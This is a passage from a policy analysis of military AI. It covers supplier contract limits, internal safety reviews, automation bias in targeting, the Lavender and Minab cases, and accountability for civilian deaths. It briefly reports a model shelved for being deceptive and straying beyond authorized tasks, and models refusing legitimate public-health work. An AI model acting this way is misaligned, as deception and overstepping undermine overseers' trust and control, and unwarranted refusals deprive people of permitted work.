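Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, add that if a company accepts the standard from the US government, it will find it harder to refuse a government whose laws permit worse abuses. They recommend that companies follow international human rights law instead. They also report that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted a similar clause with an "irrevocable" license. Under such terms, the supplier of a program that ranks welfare claimants might be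 unable to withdraw it after discovering a serious flaw.

The claim that the law already covers the uses that suppliers ban is mostly untrue, but its defenders can fairly reply that suppliers' terms are vague too. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed definition, and a company's lawyers have no special authority to supply one. Human rights law also needs someone to interpret it. The best solution would be for Congress to define the banned uses.

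The third premise has some support. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its bans. No commander could work that way during an attack. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes the court's majority opinion, in which the judges worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Claude's refusals at the public health agency show that models sometimes reject legitimate work.

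Anthropic presented evidence that it could not shut down an installed model, and the government did not rebut it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it. A ban written into a contract is less dangerous than an unexpected refusal because planners know about it in advance and can use something else for the forbidden task.

The concern about unpredictability is also an argument against the clause. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas said that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If so, the government has reason to test the model thoroughly and keep a backup, but it also has reason not to let the model choose whom to kill.

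The three premises together justify a narrower rule than the Pentagon's. Suppliers should not approve individual operations or be able to switch off a system during one, but they should be free to exclude specific uses before signing a contract. A good contract would describe the excluded uses in plain terms, such as "selecting a target that no person has approved", and cite any policy as it stood on a fixed date. It would also give the customer time to move to another supplier, and send disputes to someone with a security clearance who works for neither side.

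### Who reviews sales and releases inside a company

Companies need to review two kinds of decision internally. They decide whether a product is safe enough to release and, before and during a sale, whether a particular customer should have it. Release reviews are easier because the company can test the model in its own laboratory, whereas reviewing a sale requires knowing what the customer is doing.

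Microsoft's 2025 inquiry shows how hard it can be for a supplier to tell whether a customer is following its terms. In May, after protests by employees, the company said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets jointly reported that Unit 8200, the military's electronic surveillance unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

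Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the Guardian's report on an Israeli military unit's use of its services. The investigators did not read the unit's stored data, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They worked from Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, and found support for parts of the report. In September, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services but kept other contracts with the Israeli military.

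This inquiry had consequences, which is rare for a review of a military customer. But journalists with inside sources prompted it, after an earlier review had missed the problem. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data off Microsoft's servers soon after the August article, so the cutoff may have had little effect on it. A review body that waits for a press report will usually act late, and on a classified American network there might never be one.

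Some review bodies can advise against a project but cannot stop it. Axon, the American maker of the Taser stun gun, had an ethics board of outside experts. In 2022, the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. Nine board members publicly resigned, which helped persuade Axon to pause the project.

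The clearest recent example of an internal review stopping a release is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

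Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, so the tests were more than a formality. It is less clear who had the power to require that decision. Under the safety framework that OpenAI published in 2025, a group of senior staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, executives decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. If the executives agreed that the model was bad, the case shows that the tests influenced them, but not what would have happened if the safety staff had wanted to stop a model that the chief executive wanted to sell.

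### The White House accord

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion as a security risk.

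The accord contained no dates, so the companies and the administration agreed on deadlines in early December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

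The commitments set no deadline for completing audits. A company could hire an auditor on December 30, release a powerful model in February and receive the audit in the summer. It would have kept its promise, although the auditor could not have influenced the release.

Good evidence that the new teams have power would be a written rule that a model can't go on sale until the team has approved it, along with a record of each time an executive overruled the team. Job titles and organization charts will not show this. Each team should send its record directly to the board committee, which should also have to approve any dismissal of the team's leader. Otherwise, the leader may hesitate to delay a product that the chief executive has promised to investors.

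Auditors most need access to the company's models, both those it sells and those it uses internally. They should also choose some of the tests themselves. A company that can replace its auditor after an unfavorable report may choose a more lenient one. Publishing the main findings would make this harder, even if the company had to withhold details that would help attackers.

Over time, the most convincing evidence that a company's internal review works would be decisions that cost the company money, such as delaying a release or canceling a sale. As with weapons reviews, a review team that has never refused anything should at least be able to show which problems it found and what the engineers changed.

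None of the dated commitments requires a company to review its customers. A team could approve a language model as safe and never learn that an army uses it to choose which villages an armed drone targets. To catch such a use and respond to it, a company would need reviewers with security clearances, a contractual right to ask how the customer uses the model, and authority to withhold the next version if the customer won't answer. If the contract allowed any lawful use, the reviewers would have little to enforce unless they could show that the use was illegal.

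## Keeping human decisions real during operations

The lawyers, testers and suppliers have finished their work before a planner opens the ranking program. If the program then puts the wrong village at the top of the list, the planner and the commander are the last people who can notice before the drone takes off. Most rules on military and government AI depend on people in their position, but a signature on an order doesn't show whether they had a real chance of catching the mistake.

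### What a person needs to catch a mistake

| Need | What it means for the planner |
|---|---|
| Time | Enough minutes to open the file behind a ranking instead of only reading the list |
| Other information | A recent patrol report or picture that did not come through the program |
| Skill | Knowing that the program handles old reports badly, and how to spot one |
| Authority to refuse | The power to take a village off the list |
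| No penalty for refusing | A career that doesn't suffer because the planner slowed things down |

A planner who lacks one of these may get little use from the others. If the planner has an hour to spare but can see only the program's own screen, they will spend the hour studying the same ten-day-old report. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists similar requirements and adds that overseers need self-control and suitable intentions. A planner who is exhausted, or who only wants to finish the list, will miss mistakes they otherwise had the means to catch.

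Independent information is especially scarce in war. Just Security's *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, by a former member of the Pentagon's civilian protection center, points out that armies have more data than ever on enemy forces but know comparatively little about civilians. A reviewer who suspects that families have moved back into a building may have no independent way to check.

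The Patriot accidents of 2003 show why skill matters. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet, the US Army told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later, an officer ordered launchers to "ready" as a preparation, not realizing that this order was the decision to fire, and the system automatically fired at another friendly aircraft. According to ARI, the officer either didn't know the order would have this effect or forgot it under pressure.

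### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice from a machine and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag. The two main military experiments measure only the first kind of mistake.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an answer that was randomly right or wrong, and the person could switch to it. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

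People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after the AI's advice. The chance rose to 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people learn its limits as they gain more knowledge.

But switching is not always a mistake. Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given them 2.5. Somebody who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a well-tested system. The curve is therefore a better measure of how much people relied on the AI than of how often they were wrong to do so.

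Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. These percentages are shares of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in about 8% of trials and civilians in about 18%.

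This is encouraging for armies, although the researchers can't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets were students answering a short survey, without the fatigue of reviewing many targets on a night shift. In both experiments, people also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance on AI, so the results may understate the bias of an operator who sees the machine's answer first.

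Even experts can do much worse when an AI suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%.

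Several conditions affect the strength of automation bias. In a randomized experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checking an AI's suggestions in a labeling task were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more of these errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A planner who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row may therefore be badly prepared to notice if the next one is wrong. The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. ARI holds that it makes automation bias worse, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that its effect may depend on the task.

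*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers more reassuring evidence from real work, a randomized trial of a chatbot that helped prepare medical consultations. The researchers could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had its help, so they found no sign that doctors simply adopted its assessments. But a doctor can check an assessment by questioning the patient, and someone reviewing a target usually has no such independent source.

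People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Operators need to know when software is likely to be wrong. Telling them to be more suspicious of it would not have helped aboard the Vincennes.

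### Can oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that most research contradicts their central assumption that people can judge when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also do harm by reassuring the public about programs that officials should have fixed or rejected, and by shifting blame from the leaders who chose the program to the clerk who accepted its output.

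Green cites a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of committing another crime, at sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness. Green argues that discretion doesn't fix these problems. Studies elsewhere found that judges often overrode such programs to detain people the software had recommended for release. Some judges were also harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same score. He argues that if the court didn't trust the scores, it should have kept them from judges until the scores improved.

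He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification and evidence.

One reply is that oversight fails under bad conditions, which governments can improve. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* takes this approach, and its conditions give an agency a more specific goal than "meaningful" review. The West Point results also suggest that some groups resist wrong advice better than others. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the program's errors.

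These replies show that human checks can work, but not that any particular check does, so Green's demand for evidence still applies. Before an army counts its planners as a safeguard, it could give them lists with known mistakes and see how many they catch. Public approval would be harder to get for secret targeting software, though a congressional committee with access to the results could partly substitute for it.

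### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written some of these conditions into law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarizes it, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
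- disregard or override it
- stop the system

Article 26 adds that the organization using the system must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. The oversight must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

This is better than requiring a human signature. Europe's data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives an agency a reason to add a person who approves everything. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that having a person approve every decision may provide no real oversight, and that somebody who monitors a system and can step in may protect people better.

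Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum workload, and it doesn't protect an employee whose manager thinks they refuse too often. It is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can see that the software has an override button but would have to watch people work to learn whether they could use it well. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border agencies.

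The Act doesn't cover purely military systems, so nothing in Article 14 binds an army that uses a program like the drone's target list.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers were the main sources. According to the report, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and the army knew about 10% of its identifications were wrong. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

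The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the original claim that operators had only seconds to decide. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they write that it was "likely incorrect" and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. But Just Security still cites the reporting that officers often treated the program's output as if it were a human decision.

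The remedy depends on which account is right. If officers had 20 seconds and no other source, the army would have to give them more time and other sources to check. But if commanders had decided how certain an identification must be before an attack, they had accepted a rate of error in advance, and an analyst who took longer but applied the same standard might have approved many of the same people. If 10% of 37,000 identifications were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth without records of how long the reviews took and what else the analysts checked.

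### A thousand targets in a day

The pace on the first day of the war in Iran, about one target every 86 seconds, would have left a single team little time for each. If several people work at once, the number of reviewers a command needs is:

*reviewers* = *targets* × *hours per review* ÷ *hours per shift*

Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or about 42 reviewers each working one twelve-hour shift. A large command could find 42 people, but the Army team of about 20 that used Maven in exercises would have had only about 14 minutes per target, even if each member worked twelve hours and did nothing else.

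The arithmetic shows that the command could carefully review a thousand strikes in a day, but only if it had enough reviewers. It doesn't show how many it had, how long they took or what they looked at. Much of the work was probably finished before the war began. General Caine said the operation followed "months and in some cases years" of planning against these targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*.

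Early planning gives reviewers more time, but the information may be out of date by the day of the strike. People reportedly warned about outdated intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. In a final check, reviewers therefore have to find out what has changed since somebody approved the target. This check can be much quicker than a full review if they have up-to-date information about the site, but it is nearly useless otherwise.

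The average pace then slowed. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) counts more than 11,000 targets struck by March 28, the 29th day. That is about 380 a day, or one every four minutes. But targets found during the war would have had less preparation than those on the original list, so the slower pace does not necessarily mean each target got more attention.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Congress could learn more by asking how many reviewers there were, how long a review typically took, how old the newest information was and what share of targets reviewers rejected.

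### Ways to improve the check

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. It argues that people can't form even a basic picture of the situation in less than about three seconds, and that the benefit of more time levels off after about seven. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defenses that have to react instantly would be exempt.

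A required five-second delay could stop a weapon from firing before its operator has understood the screen. It would add almost no protection when an operator approves a list of targets, because one person could still approve 1,000 of them in 83 minutes. The 20 seconds reported for reviewing each Lavender target would also comply. ARI's evidence includes a laboratory study of how quickly drivers grasp a traffic scene, a much simpler task than finding out whether an army has left a village. ARI itself calls the delay a minimum that can't guarantee real oversight.

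A limit on approval speed would suit target lists better. If the army required half an hour per target, a planner on a twelve-hour shift could approve no more than 24. The army could still go faster by adding trained reviewers. But a fixed limit would require the same review time for an isolated radar station as for an apartment block, so the required time should depend on how many civilians may be nearby. Reviewers might also wait out the required time without looking at anything.

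Planted test cases can show whether human planners catch the software's mistakes. Airport security services already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An army could add false targets to its planners' target lists, such as a village that its own records show the enemy has left. If a group of planners catches 30 of 50 such cases, its true detection rate probably lies between about 46% and 74%. Regular tests might also keep people alert when the software is nearly always right. But the false targets have to resemble the software's real mistakes, and the system must remove them before anyone can order an attack on one.

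The results would also show how much a second reviewer might add. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that each reviewer catches 60% of the errors. One reviewer would miss eight. A second, working independently, would reduce that to about three. The improvement could be much smaller if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval or reads the same outdated report. Reviewing every target twice would also require about 84 people instead of 42. Gillibrand's Senate bill would require fewer reviewers because only uncertain or unusual outputs would get additional human review, but this misses errors the software makes with high confidence.

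Training is worth having, but Green cites studies in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. Several of the Senate bills would require training, but Just Security finds that they don't specify what the training should contain or how it should address overreliance. A separate bill by Senators Kelly and Tom Cotton, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, would require the Pentagon to study where AI improves or weakens people's performance. Instructors could use the results to design exercises around the mistakes operators make.

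The planner could also look at the latest picture of a village and write down whether it contains a military target before seeing the program's ranking. That takes longer, so an army might reserve it for attacks near civilians. Explanations from the software are a less dependable substitute. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase overreliance, though they help when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone.

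None of this helps much if refusing a target damages a planner's career. The rules could require a commander who overrules a refusal to sign for that decision and give a reason. Supervisors should also judge planners by the errors they catch in planted cases, not by how many targets they approve, because counting approvals makes the fastest planner look like the best.

### When waiting costs lives

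The military replies that delay can also kill people. Destroying a missile launcher before it fires may save everyone in the building its missile would have hit. Retired Air Force general David Deptula says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents is unlikely to be useful in a war with a power like China, where the pace and scale would be different.

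Some defenses must fire within seconds. In the Tornado accident, the Patriot's operator had less than ten seconds between detecting the aircraft and the missile hitting it. With missile defenses like this, people make the useful decisions earlier, when they choose whether to switch on automatic firing, in which direction, and with what information about friendly and civilian flights. Even if a minimum decision time doesn't apply to these crews, the Patriot accidents are a reason to train and test them more thoroughly.

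The argument is weaker for fixed targets. CENTCOM's list for Iran includes headquarters buildings, which an army can study for months before striking them in a single night, so the review doesn't have to be as fast as the attack. A mobile launcher may be gone in minutes, so reviewers need rules prepared in advance, such as a ban on attacking if they can't get a current view of the people around the launcher.

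AI could also speed up the checking. Just Security suggests using it to keep lists of protected sites current and to estimate how damage to a power station would affect a hospital. At the drone's headquarters, a simple program could flag every village whose latest report is more than a day old. The planner could then spend the morning checking those villages, and the commander could keep the drone away from any that remain unchecked.

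## Recording, investigating and answering for harm

Suppose the commander sends the drone to an unchecked village anyway, and the drone kills a farmer in his truck. An investigator who arrives a week later will want to know why the program ranked that village first, whether the planner could see that the report was ten days old, and who allowed the flight. Witnesses can answer some of these questions, but they forget and may want to protect themselves. If nobody stored the program's inputs and output at the time, the investigator may never find out what it recommended or why.

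### What to keep

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The model's name and version, with a stored copy | Whether this version passed its tests, and whether it repeats the mistake |
| The inputs and their dates | Whether the information was wrong or old |
| The output, with any score or warning | What the program recommended |
| The screen as the planner saw it | Whether a warning was in plain view or two menus away |
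| The time spent and the files opened | Whether the planner checked anything |
| Everyone who approved, refused or overruled | Who knew about the problem |

An army has to store a language model's output because the model may answer the same question differently the next day. It also has to record which model gave the answer, because an investigator can't test a recommendation without knowing which model produced it. Maven used Anthropic's Claude during the war in Iran, but Just Security cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that xAI's Grok also contributed to Maven's work there, in a period when US forces struck 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

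An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, proposes that units review each strike recommended by AI and record the model, its confidence score, the checks people made, and any doubts about its training data. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple scale for such records. A weapon scores zero if no log of its individual actions survives, and one if the military keeps logs of those actions that somebody outside the unit can review. Outside review matters because the unit that made a mistake has the most reason to get rid of the record.

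Two of the American proposals of 2026 would help an investigator reconstruct a single decision. Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions, and Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for the AI uses with the gravest consequences. Schiff's bill and Section 1647 of the Senate committee's defense bill would instead create repositories of incidents and failures, and Section 1502 of the House bill would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and weaknesses. Repositories are better for finding patterns, such as a drone that repeatedly attacks the same model of tractor.

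Just Security finds that the Senate bills give little guidance on which information the military must keep, and that most of them focus on technical failures. If a planner approves the village too quickly and the drone works as designed, the farmer's death might never enter a repository because no component failed. Congress could close this gap by requiring the military to preserve all the records in the table whenever there is a credible report of a civilian death.

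An enemy who stole detailed logs would learn what the army knows and how it chooses targets, and planners may write less candidly if they expect a prosecutor to read their notes. These risks justify restricting access to the records, but not deleting them.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name. They include 123 children, all aged 13 or younger.

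The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. According to Just Security, photographed fragments match the Tomahawk cruise missile, and a video shows a Tomahawk hitting the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door on the same day. No other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible. But according to Airwars, as of June the US government had officially conceded only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

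The school building had once belonged to the base, but by 2016 a wall separated the two, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. In 2019, an American analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school. According to press reports summarized in a July letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), the note had no effect because the analyst had entered it in a program that was not connected to the database planners use to develop targets. Others reviewed the site several more times without updating the database.

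US Central Command then built the coordinates for the strike using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites two sources who said senior commanders had bypassed the warnings about old intelligence for "expediency". American forces also have an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether anyone used it before this campaign.

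Most of this comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it. But several news organizations have reported that the data was outdated, and their accounts largely agree.

### What part did AI play?

It is much less clear whether AI contributed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the base was probably on a target list that people had compiled over decades. They said the military mainly used AI at that time to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because even an internet search could have turned up the school.

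That is true only of software that checks sources outside the military's own database. A program that drew on the same old entry would have made the same error faster. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in the campaign, so Maven may have handled this target too.

In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. By October, they seemed to be partly to blame. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relays a Bloomberg account that the Pentagon's internal report lists overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images as contributing causes.

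This is secondhand, and it doesn't show what the software did. Maven might have recommended the site, or displayed a target that people had already chosen. Commanders might also have assumed that a target on the screen had passed a recent check. Any of these could fit both accounts. The records in the table above would settle the question, especially a copy of the screen on which somebody approved the strike.

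### How the inquiry stalled

After a strike goes wrong, investigators first establish what the weapon hit. They then secure the evidence, trace the target back from the launch to the original intelligence, and compare each decision with the rules. Finally, they recommend punishments, payments or repairs to the system, and their superiors decide what to accept and what to publish. In the Minab case, the early steps went quickly:

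- By about March 7, analysts had finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible.
- In March, the military opened a formal investigation. Investigators planned to interview everyone involved, from planners to the people who carried out the strike, Michigan Public (2026) reported.
- In April, an officer from outside Central Command submitted the findings.
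- In May, Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised to publish an unclassified version, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).
- In July, the 25 senators complained that Congress had still not received the investigation.
- In October, Hegseth's advisers told colleagues that the report would not come out before the elections on November 3. Officials described it as all but complete for months.

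By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts usually go through all the satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a notable strike, and said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed. Commanders who were still bombing Iran therefore couldn't learn from the interviews. One source thought the Pentagon feared another embarrassing assessment, like the one in 2025 that contradicted President Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites.

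A US official, however, told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years. This plausibly explains part of the delay, since the error dates from 2019 or earlier, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't publish an interim account. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, killing 42 people, the military released a redacted report of its investigation less than seven months later.

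The Pentagon has also lost many of the people who could do this work. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff members in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. Those who remain may not investigate major incidents such as Minab, officials told The Intercept (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the defense bill would withhold much of the travel money for Hegseth's office until he hands over the unredacted investigations, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

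### Who can be held responsible, and for what

An investigation establishes facts, but a court or a commander needs proof of particular things before anyone has to answer for them.

| Route | What somebody must prove | What often blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecuting the operator | An unlawful killing, with intent for most war crimes or serious negligence for manslaughter | An honest mistake about the target; a government unwilling to prosecute its own soldiers |
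| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | No subordinate committed a crime |
| Discipline | Neglect of a duty or breach of an order | Superiors decide, often in private |
| State responsibility | The state's forces did it, and it broke the state's international obligations | Few courts can hear the case without the state's consent |
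| Suing the government | A legal wrong that caused the harm | Immunity for combat and for harm abroad; state secrets |
| Suing the supplier | A defective product that caused the harm | Defenses for military contractors; secret evidence |

The sailors who launched the missiles at Minab probably believed the coordinates marked a naval base. Without evidence that they knew otherwise, a prosecutor would have no case against them. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings are more exposed to prosecution. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003 that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, although the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court, so in practice American military prosecutors would decide whether to charge anyone.

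They could consider lesser charges such as dereliction of duty. Much would then depend on how obvious the mistake was. Albergotti describes the changes in the satellite images as subtle, while the Asser Institute holds that recent images unmistakably showed a school, with painted walls and sports fields. An official legal opinion can also protect people who relied on it, though it would be hard to argue that one covered an ignored warning.

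Command responsibility, which Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I set out, is of limited use here because it covers only commanders who let their subordinates commit crimes. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, there is no crime to prevent or punish. The drone raises the same problem, because a machine can't commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander was personally reckless in launching the drone, for example by ignoring the age of the report.

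Discipline requires less proof than prosecution, so it is more common. After the Kunduz strike, the military disciplined 16 people, some with reprimands or removal from command, but prosecuted none. Families of the dead saw this as far too little. The discipline did at least reach several levels of the organization, which prosecuting one gunner would not have done.

A state can be held responsible without anyone identifying a guilty individual. Nayak and colleagues explain that under Article 4 of the international rules on state responsibility, whatever a state's armed forces do counts as the state's own act. This holds whether a soldier or a machine chose the target. Somebody still has to prove that the act broke an obligation. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence in Minab was a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would be such a breach.

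After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the passengers sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because American law does not allow such suits over combat. Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

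Suppliers have a further defense in American courts. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, a military contractor can usually escape liability for a design flaw if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. The company that made the drone's image software could lose this defense if it had hidden the software's poor test results in snow. But the farmer's family would need the test data to prove that, and the government could withhold the data as a state secret.

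### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than immunity and secrecy. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn will do harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together, the two arguments go like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it.
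2. Nobody can fully foresee or control a machine that learns and makes its own choices.
3. The machine can't be responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
4. When such a machine wrongly kills someone, there may therefore be nobody who is responsible.
5. An army can fight justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the civilians it kills.
6. Armies should therefore not use such machines.

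Sparrow considers the obvious candidates for blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets. The commander ordered the mission but did not pick the target. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them fully but are too young to be blamed themselves.

The usual reply is that responsibility doesn't require foreseeing each act. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is responsible for doing so, even though they can't predict which child it will bite. Similarly, a commander who sends the drone over a village without knowing who is there risks other people's lives, and can be held responsible for that decision even if nobody could have predicted which truck the drone would hit.

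The claim about control also fits today's weapons poorly. The drone's software doesn't learn during a flight, and its testers can estimate how often it mistakes a farmer's truck for a military one. Sparrow was writing about future weapons with far more independence, so this reply limits the argument without refuting it. The reply would be weaker if armies fielded drones that retrained themselves between attacks.

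Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), question whether someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. Engineers design bridges to a tolerable risk of collapse, and if a bridge falls even though everyone did their job, perhaps nobody is to blame. Officials could likewise set a tolerable failure rate for a weapon and answer for that choice. The comparison is helpful, but people who cross a bridge also benefit from it, while farmers living under a drone bear the risk for an army that may not be theirs.

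The remaining gap is narrower than the one Matthias and Sparrow described. Suppose the drone passed its tests, the commander checked the village that morning, and the drone still killed a farmer who drove in an hour later. Perhaps no one deserves prison, but the family has still lost someone, and the state chose to fly the drone. Compensation can fill this gap fairly in a way that criminal law can't.

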